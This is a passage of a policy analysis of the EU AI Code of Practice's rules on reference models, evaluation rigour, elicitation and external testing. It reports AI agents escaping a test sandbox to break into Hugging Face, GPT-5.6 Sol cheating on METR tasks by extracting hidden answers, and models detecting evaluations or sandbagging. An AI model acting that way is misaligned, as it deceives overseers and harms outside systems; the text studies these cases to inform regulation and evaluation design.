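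Appendix 2 lets a signatory compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The signatory makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on the risk from chemical and biological weapons but not on the risk from cyber offence.

To be a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, after which the AI Office received its Model Report. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The chapter assumes that a company knows its own models well enough. It assumes this of another company's model only if the signatory has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including its parameters, the numbers set in training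 that determine how the model behaves.

The publication-date route is generous because it allows models that never went through the chapter's assessment. Signatories do not have to reassess older models before using them as references, but they can also compare a new model with one whose risks nobody has examined to the same standard.

The new model then has to pass three tests:

- **Scenarios.** After identifying the model's risks, the signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
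- **Benchmarks.** On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
- **Characteristics.** The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

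A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model must still be evaluated. The signatory must complete the full assessment before release, including its own tests, and justify the comparison in the Model Report. The exemption removes most outside scrutiny. The signatory does not have to use external evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-month updates are not required either. The signatory also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

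### Which way doubt counts

The result of the benchmark test depends on how a signatory treats chance. Suppose the reference model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly (124) and the new one 64% (128). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is √(0.64 × 0.36/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 4.8 percentage points. A two-point gap could easily be due to chance. With the same percentages on 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

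| Questions | Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +2 points | 4.8 points | −7.5 to +11.5 points |
| 10,000 | +2 points | 0.7 points | +0.7 to +3.3 points |

This formula treats the two models' results as independent. Because both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually be more precise. If they disagreed on only 20 of the 200 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is still too large to distinguish the gap from luck.

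Treating scores as equal whenever their difference is within the margin of error would reward poor measurement, since a company could make almost any gap disappear by using a short enough benchmark. It could argue that the new model passes based on the 200-question result, but the same argument would fail with 10,000 questions.

Doubt should count against the exemption. Under the wording, the margin of error itself has to be negligible, and 4.8 points is not. Appendix 2 also requires signatories to account for uncertainty, including measurement errors, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when they apply the benchmark and characteristics tests. With 200 questions, the new model's true score could be 11 points higher than the reference's, and a signatory that cannot rule this out has no basis for calling the models equal.

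On this reading, the larger benchmark can help the signatory even though it shows that the new model is better. The true gap is very probably below 3.5 points, and the signatory can try to argue that such a small increase does not materially raise the risk. Suppose it tolerates a gap of up to five points and requires the whole 95% interval to lie below that. The 10,000-question result meets this requirement, but the 200-question result does not. With the same scores, the benchmark would need about 2,000 questions to pass. Even two models that both scored 62% would fail on 200 questions, because the interval would extend to about 9.5 points.

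The rule has to tolerate small leads, because the new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant benchmark. If two equally capable models were run on five independent benchmarks, the new one would score higher on at least one about 97% of the time, ignoring ties. Counting every tiny lead would therefore deny the exemption to nearly every model that was only as safe as its reference.

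The chapter sets neither the tolerance nor the width of the safety margin. The margin also does not apply to the scenario test, where the largest uncertainty may be whether the company has failed to imagine a new route to harm.

Small increases could also add up over several releases. If each model became the reference for the next, five successive gains of two points would produce a model ten points better than the original, even though each step looked unimportant. It is unclear whether the chapter allows this. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, while under Appendix 2, models that relied on the exemption have skipped or reduced parts of it. The safer interpretation is that an exempt model cannot serve as a reference, and signatories would do better to keep comparing new models with the fully assessed one.

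### The six-month repair period

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence gives the signatory reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Any model that relied on it then loses the basis for its exemption. The signatory has six months to either find another suitable reference or fulfil all the duties it had been exempt from, such as bringing in external evaluators.

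The six-month repair period is long for a widely used model, and it matches the longest normal interval between updates for a company's most capable models. But the signatory's other commitments still apply during that period. If the evidence that disqualified the reference model also undermines the case for the newer model, Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment within a reasonable time. If the signatory no longer considers the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to add safeguards or, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

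### The Hugging Face incident

All these rules depend on when a model reaches the market. In July 2026, a serious incident involved a model that had not yet done so. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which the models escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

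OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research model it had never released. On the ordinary reading of "placing on the market", OpenAI did not yet have to do a full assessment of that model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the incident was a reason to reassess it under Measure 7.6.

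Other parts of the chapter do cover unreleased models. Its recitals extend risk management to development before release, and trigger points apply throughout a model's life. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and "use" includes the signatory's own use. But the chapter sets no deadline before internal use for completing the assessment that would support this judgement, so a company could rely on lighter-touch tests until shortly before release.

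The duty to report serious incidents also applies during development. A signatory has five days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, both briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information to follow.

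An earlier full assessment might not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during an evaluation. Testing a model's hacking ability properly means giving it tools and room to use them, so stricter evaluation can create danger if the test environment is weak. The chapter mentions sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software, as a protection against a model copying itself out of the company. Its security commitment concerns stolen or leaked models and does not directly address a model that stays where it is and attacks somebody else's computers. The AI Office has since asked developers whether their models can break out of the environments they run in, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

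### Internal use and the research exemption

The AI Office may be unable to enforce these duties before a model is released. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not on the market or in service, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption works when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The Code creates no binding obligations of its own, so a signatory that neglected its trigger points for a model it never released might face no legal consequence.

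Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the exemption were broad enough to cover models that break out of their tests. In his view, the danger begins when a technology becomes available inside a company, before the public can use it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, criticised Europe's initial response as "silence".

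Defenders think the existing text is sufficient. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has defended the rules as covering the whole life cycle of models, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

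The Commission told MLex in September that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not give companies legal certainty. If testing counted as market placement, signatories also could not meet the requirement to evaluate a model before placing it on the market, because the evaluation itself would place it there. Treating internal use as market placement makes more sense when a company's staff use a model for everyday work, because the company can finish testing before that use begins.

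A Commission official later said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could set off the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. The reading avoids the circularity and could support a duty to report, which fits Bastians and Herbosch's view that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. It does not help with evaluation, because a duty that begins when a model escapes cannot require the company to have tested it thoroughly beforehand.

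## Scientific rigour and elicitation

In the full assessment before release, a signatory's evaluations must meet the standards in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3. A low score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the testers made a mistake, gave up too soon or did not notice that the model was underperforming on purpose. Most of Appendix 3 consists of duties that help rule out these other explanations.

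### Choosing the tests

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or speech. If a model accepts photographs, a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon should include pictures of failed laboratory work, because a struggling amateur might well send the model such pictures. Signatories must also use information from outside the model to design the tests. If a forecast suggests that attackers will soon combine models with a particular hacking tool, they have reason to test with that tool.

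The tests must assess the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a signatory need not assess all four for every risk. A company testing whether a model could help users with chemical weapons can reasonably concentrate on capabilities, since the harmful intent comes from the user. Testing capabilities alone would be hard to defend for loss of control, because the chapter lists misalignment and power-seeking among the possible causes.

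Besides benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, the measure's examples include question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and simulations. A question-and-answer set takes few resources to run, but it measures knowledge, and a model that can explain a software attack may be unable to carry one out. A task-based evaluation checks whether the model completes a job, often with tools. A simulation puts the model in a staged situation, such as a fictional company's network, and records what it does over many steps.

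The Code requires open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", the last of which are traits the model was not trained to have. For example, a tester might notice that a model asked to repair a program has rewritten the program's checks, and then look for the same behaviour elsewhere. This exploration is unscripted, so it is difficult to reconcile with the duty to produce reproducible results. Testers can address this by keeping full records and turning each discovery into a fixed test that others can repeat.

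### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free from methodological errors. Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of how to show this, and signatories may choose among them.

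Several of the examples come from ordinary statistics, such as using large enough samples and controlling for other factors that could explain a result. Suppose a model fails all ten of its attempts to write a working exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. If the model fails all 100 of 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The AI Office can therefore learn very little from a report of "no successes" that omits the number of attempts.

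Other examples concern problems particular to AI. Developers should keep test questions out of the training data, for instance by filtering out text that contains canary strings (unique markers added to tests for this purpose). Testers should vary the prompts and safeguards, and closely inspect trajectories (step-by-step records of what the model did). When people grade the answers, testers should guard against bias, for example by not telling graders which model wrote each answer. The glossary also suggests techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight.

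External validity concerns whether the results reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory may show it by documenting the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. For example, a hacking test on a network with no defenders would overstate what the model could do against a bank with a security team. Documentation can show the AI Office this difference, but not how large the resulting error is.

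Reproducibility means that other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory can show this through peer review, through independent reproductions or by "securely releasing" its test materials to the AI Office. Publishing the materials instead could let test questions enter the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability being tested.

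### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

A test can follow an established method and still produce no usable result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

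METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of checks. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mainly on how it scored these attempts.

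| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If it counts cheating as success, it treats finding a leaked answer as equivalent to days of programming, though the exploits do show some hacking skill. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

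METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on figures from the model's developer.

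The case shows that a state-of-the-art evaluation can lack internal validity for a particular model. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be both state-of-the-art and internally valid, but does not specify what a signatory should do when the best available method stops giving valid results. The signatory could repair the tasks and test again, or treat the spread of results as uncertainty and widen its safety margin under Measure 4.1. It could not report 11.3 hours alone, because the Model Report must describe how it scored its evaluations.

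Detailed inspection of trajectories, one of the glossary's examples, also accounts for the difference between the low and high estimates. A tester that relied only on automatic scoring would have counted successful cheats as solved tasks. Any cheating that METR missed would make even its lowest estimate too high. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get a different rate from the same model.

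### Eliciting the model's full range

In the Code's glossary, elicitation covers a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects, and aims to measure the full range likely to be attainable. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging. Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out an ability because the testers used poor prompts or gave the model too little time.

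The appendix lists several techniques. Testers can adapt the model's test-time compute, the computing power it uses to work on an answer, for instance by letting it reason for longer. They can raise rate limits, which cap how many requests it handles in a given time. They can add tools, such as a terminal for running commands, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work through a long task in steps and remember what it has done. They can also use prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may serve both aims, because training on good answers could bring out an ability that earlier prompts had missed or that the model was concealing.

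Whatever techniques a signatory chooses, it must meet two minimum requirements. The first is to match the elicitation abilities of the malicious actors in its risk scenarios. If the model's parameters are public, such actors can fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the signatory has to test the fine-tuned model's capabilities. If the model is available only through the signatory's own service, attackers may be limited to clever prompts and external software, unless the signatory also offers fine-tuning to customers.

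The signatory must also test the model in the way people are likely to use it, including with the tools and scaffolding they are likely to connect to it. This covers uses that the signatory plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models if the signatory cannot rule out the same use of its own. For example, a company that markets its model as a chatbot would have to test it as a coding agent if it knows that customers use similar models that way and cannot rule out the same use of its own.

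The requirement to match malicious actors depends partly on how skilled the signatory assumes they are. For protection against theft, the glossary describes one type of attacker in detail: a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Appendix 3.2 has no equivalent description, so a signatory whose scenarios include only lone amateurs would face a much easier standard than one whose scenarios include a well-funded criminal group.

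### How many attempts to allow

The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, its chance of failing all ten of ten independent attempts is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so its chance of solving the task at least once is about 89%. Developers call this measure pass@10, where 10 is the number of attempts. In general, if the success rate of one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

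| Attempts allowed | Task solved in 20% of single attempts | Task solved in 2% of single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% |
| 12 | 93% | 22% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 64% |

A company with a threshold of 50% would conclude that a model cannot do the first task if the company allowed one attempt, but that it can if the company allowed five. On the second task, the model's success rate would be below the threshold with twelve attempts and above it with fifty.

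The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. An average score across many tasks does not meet these conditions. If a model always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 80, its average is also 20%, but extra attempts will not raise it.

The right number of attempts also depends on whether the attacker can recognise success. Someone trying to break into a server finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so they could realistically make 50 attempts with little effort. Someone who receives 50 different sets of steps for making a toxin may have no way to tell which is correct, and testing each in a laboratory would be slow and dangerous. Pass@50 is therefore a sensible measure for many cyber tests but could exaggerate the danger in a test of biological knowledge. Appendix 3.2 does not set a number, and the requirement to match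 malicious actors is the best guide to choosing one.

### What developers disclosed

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the requirements of Appendix 3.2 to compare what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for one model each. It found relevant information for three of them.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits (caps on how much text the model may process) in cyber tests and pass@5 results in a test of long-form virology questions. It revised its prompts after analysing failures in CBRN tests and also used helpful-only variants of the model, which lack the usual refusals. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported pass@12 results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden text string. It also said it used helpful-only variants, scaffolding and special prompts where relevant, but did not specify in which evaluations.

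For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 in tests of deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. On a task that a model solves in 2% of attempts, the smallest and largest numbers of attempts used by these three companies would give success rates of 10% and 64%. This makes the published scores difficult to compare, but it doesn't show which company tested hardest, because the companies used these numbers of attempts for different tests.

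The institute assigned "Not Mentioned" to the other five developers: Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok 4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max). The label means that the institute found no public account of elicitation, so the companies may still have done some. The Model Report must contain details of elicitation, but the public may see only a summary.

The comparison is evidence of how unevenly developers reported their methods in the Code's first months and how little an outsider could check, but it does not measure compliance. Of the five developers, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only xAI as a signatory, and only for this chapter. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the August 2027 deadline for older models applies.

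### Testing safeguards under attack

Appendix 3.3 covers tests of how well a model's safeguards work. Testers need refusals switched on for these tests, although they switch them off to find out what the model can do. The breadth and depth of the tests depend on how much the signatory relies on a safeguard when it judges the risk acceptable. For example, filters matter little if a model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, but they need thorough testing if the model could help and the signatory plans to release it because it expects the filters to stop misuse.

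The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, and jailbreaking, which uses prompts to get around them. Signatories must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who sends 100 independently worded requests still has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The company can reduce that chance by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests, so testing the whole defence against a persistent attacker is more informative than measuring the filter alone. The Model Report must compare the risks of the model when fully elicited with the risks when its safeguards are in place. This lets the AI Office see how much of the company's case depends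 on the safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

The second aim of elicitation, minimising deception, is harder to achieve. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and then underperforming or otherwise undermining oversight. A model that recognises an evaluation can also distort a test of its propensities. It may behave well under observation and differently with real users, or misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

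In September 2026, researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and the UK AI Security Institute published *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), which measures how well a model can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats. They showed the transcripts to 12 models acting as judges and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. For each judge, they first searched a pool of 20 questions for the combination of up to five that best brought out its ability.

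The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. Google's models improved from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's improved from 0.76 to 0.89, but that series runs from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, so size may explain part of the increase.

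All twelve judges did much better than chance, but small differences between them are less reliable. Li and colleagues found that judges of every family tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, enough to change the order of the judges. The scores above do not include their correction for this effect. The real-use transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

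The result is also closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked directly. A model that recognises a test when asked may never consider the question during a task. Li and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the judges answered honestly, but a model inclined to sandbag could do so on this test too.

Some models mention being evaluated without being prompted to. Li and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of test runs for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

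Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. As *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that expressed awareness had only a limited effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that expressed awareness was associated with safer behaviour across models and caused Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to refuse more requests on the FORTRESS safety test.

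One possible explanation is that different ways of recognising a test can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. The researchers then inserted statements of each kind into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. An average over both kinds could therefore show no effect. The result comes from one model and one dataset, so it does not settle the disagreement.

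Testers also cannot rely on a model's reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, after Schoen and colleagues trained models further on synthetic documents describing how evaluations work, the models scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. This complicates reproducibility, because publishing an evaluation's design helps other researchers repeat it but may also teach future models what a test looks like.

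A more direct remedy is to change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 among the evidence that such adjustments change safety-related behaviour. Developers can use the technique on their own models, but outside testers need access to the model's internals.

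No one has shown that these techniques reliably remove the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Appendix 3 has no rule for that outcome. The signatory would presumably have to treat the missing assessment as uncertainty and allow for it in its safety margin, since Measure 4.1 requires the margin to cover under-elicitation.

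METR raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's misbehaviour fairly obvious, and took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to evade detection. It added that traditional testing before release cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

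### Is "at least state-of-the-art" a standard?

Measure 3.2 and Appendices 3.2 and 3.3 all require "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and opinions differ on whether this phrase is flexible or empty. The think tank interface, which studies European technology policy, describes the dilemma for regulators. Very specific rules for a fast-moving technology may be obsolete before they take effect, but companies don't know how to comply with rules that are too vague.

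The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the case for flexibility. In 2025, a drafter could reasonably have made METR's time-horizon suite the chapter's required test for software ability. Signatories would then have had to keep running it even though, by June 2026, it could no longer reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model. In the chapter's recitals, signatories also recognise that more efficient alternatives with equal or better safety outcomes should count as advancing the state of the art.

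The objection is that no one can tell when a signatory has met the standard, because researchers at the forefront of the field disagree, for example about the effects of test awareness. A company can also promise to meet the standard without saying how. METR's template for a company Framework includes a commitment to "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities". A company could adopt that line and still decide later whether to fine-tune its model or how many attempts to allow.

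In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code wrote that the AI Office should continually complement it with guidance on how to comply as the field develops. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. A regulator can discuss elicitation case by case with that many companies, but a vague standard becomes harder to apply evenly as the number grows. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

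The chapter is easier to enforce than the phrase suggests, though critics are right that the phrase alone is too vague to check. The AI Office would struggle to certify that a company's elicitation was the best possible, but it could show that a company had clearly fallen short, for example by testing only a version that refuses dangerous requests or by ignoring a fine-tuning method that any attacker could download. A much better result from outside researchers using public tools soon after release would be strong evidence. Each of these failures breaches one of the two minimum requirements, whatever the state of the art.

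### How much testing is proportionate

The EU legal principle of proportionality also limits what the AI Office can demand. The Office's measures must be suitable for their purpose, necessary to achieve it and balanced against the burden they impose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applies these three tests to model evaluation. Nine of its 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *New paper in Science* (2026), the European Commission describes the article as a significant contribution by its staff but says it does not represent the AI Office's views.

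A suitable evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria, which they link to Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3. The test should be realistic, so a cyber test might include noisy data and human error. It should be sensitive enough to detect real changes in ability, which excludes tests so easy or so hard that every model gets the same score. It should also be specific to the risk and rigorous.

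An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how far it intrudes on the company's business or requires access to sensitive parts of the model. The balancing step is to judge whether the burden is clearly out of proportion to the information gained, given the model's risk and the company's size. The regulator can also consider how far a company caused its own constraints. A company that left two weeks for testing because it had already announced a launch date would have a weak claim that a longer test was too burdensome.

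The article illustrates this with three test suites for finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code segments that contain the flaws, so failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and includes a wider range of tasks, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, apparently at the highest cost. The regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, then the others if there were signs of higher risk.

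This tiered approach fits the chapter fairly well, since signatories already start with lighter-touch tests and may rely on a less advanced method that conclusively rules out a risk. But Mougan and colleagues' balancing step would also let the AI Office accept a less effective test when a better one is too burdensome, which is a lower standard than the state of the art that signatories have promised. Proportionality limits what the AI Office may impose, so it does not by itself release a company from a voluntary commitment, though it could make the AI Office reluctant to insist on the most expensive test.

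The approach also depends on a model failing a test that needs few resources because it lacks the capability being tested. Mougan and colleagues say that a model must fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before testers can stop. A model that lacks the right tools, or that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, may fail HonestCyberEval as completely as one that knows nothing about hacking. A signatory that wants to stop after such a test would therefore first have to elicit the model's capabilities properly, which would use up some of the resources saved.

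Mougan and colleagues leave the hardest questions to further research. Regulators have no agreed minimum for how informative a test must be, and no method for deciding when two tests are equally effective, since one may be more realistic and the other more precise. Mougan and colleagues urge researchers who develop evaluations to document how effective and burdensome their tests are and to compare them with other tests. Until researchers do this, the AI Office will have to decide case by case how much testing it can require.

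## Who evaluates, inside and outside the company

An evaluation's findings also depend on who runs it and how much of the model they can see. Appendix 3.4 sets conditions for every team that evaluates a model, including the signatory's own staff. Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by independent external evaluators before release, and Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to let such evaluators continue testing afterwards.

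### What every evaluation team must have

Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore needs people who understand laboratory work as well as people who understand AI models. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
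- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new

A security researcher without a degree could therefore qualify on the strength of past work.

The team must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's activations, its gradients (which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the output), its logits (the raw scores for each possible next piece of text) and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. A tester who sees only final answers may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it, and the reasoning or activations can provide some evidence. Deep access also makes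 theft or leaks easier, so the signatory must protect the evaluations with suitable security measures.

The team also needs information such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. The team can use the training data to check whether the model has already seen the test questions. Computing budgets must allow for long, parallel and repeated runs, and the team must have enough staff and engineering support to check the results for bugs and refusals.

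The appendix's example of 20 business days covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A signatory could justify a shorter period for a familiar automated benchmark, but a human uplift study would usually take longer because it involves recruiting participants.

Appendix 3.4 does not require internal evaluators to be independent of the colleagues who want to release the model. Measure 8.1, on responsibility within the company, partly makes up for this. One step a signatory can take to satisfy it is to put risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The evaluators still work for the company they assess. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that evaluations can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to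 Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

### External evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires testing by qualified outsiders as well as by the company itself. The duty applies to each systemic risk, so hiring outside hackers to test cyber offence does not meet it for biological weapons. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed the requirement during drafting because independent assessment brings in a broader range of expertise and makes results easier to trust.

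Outside testing is not required for similarly safe or safer models. It is also not required when a signatory searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies those it identifies, but still fails to appoint any. The signatory must then treat the lack of outside testing as a further source of uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

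External evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk being evaluated and experience evaluating models, so a virologist who has never tested a model would need a technical partner. They must also have information security protocols and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The signatory must give them the same standard of access, information, time and resources as its own team, subject to background checks on contractors who could read or alter unreleased model parameters.

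The signatory may not undermine the tests by storing or analysing their inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could keep an evaluator's unpublished questions and train later models on them.

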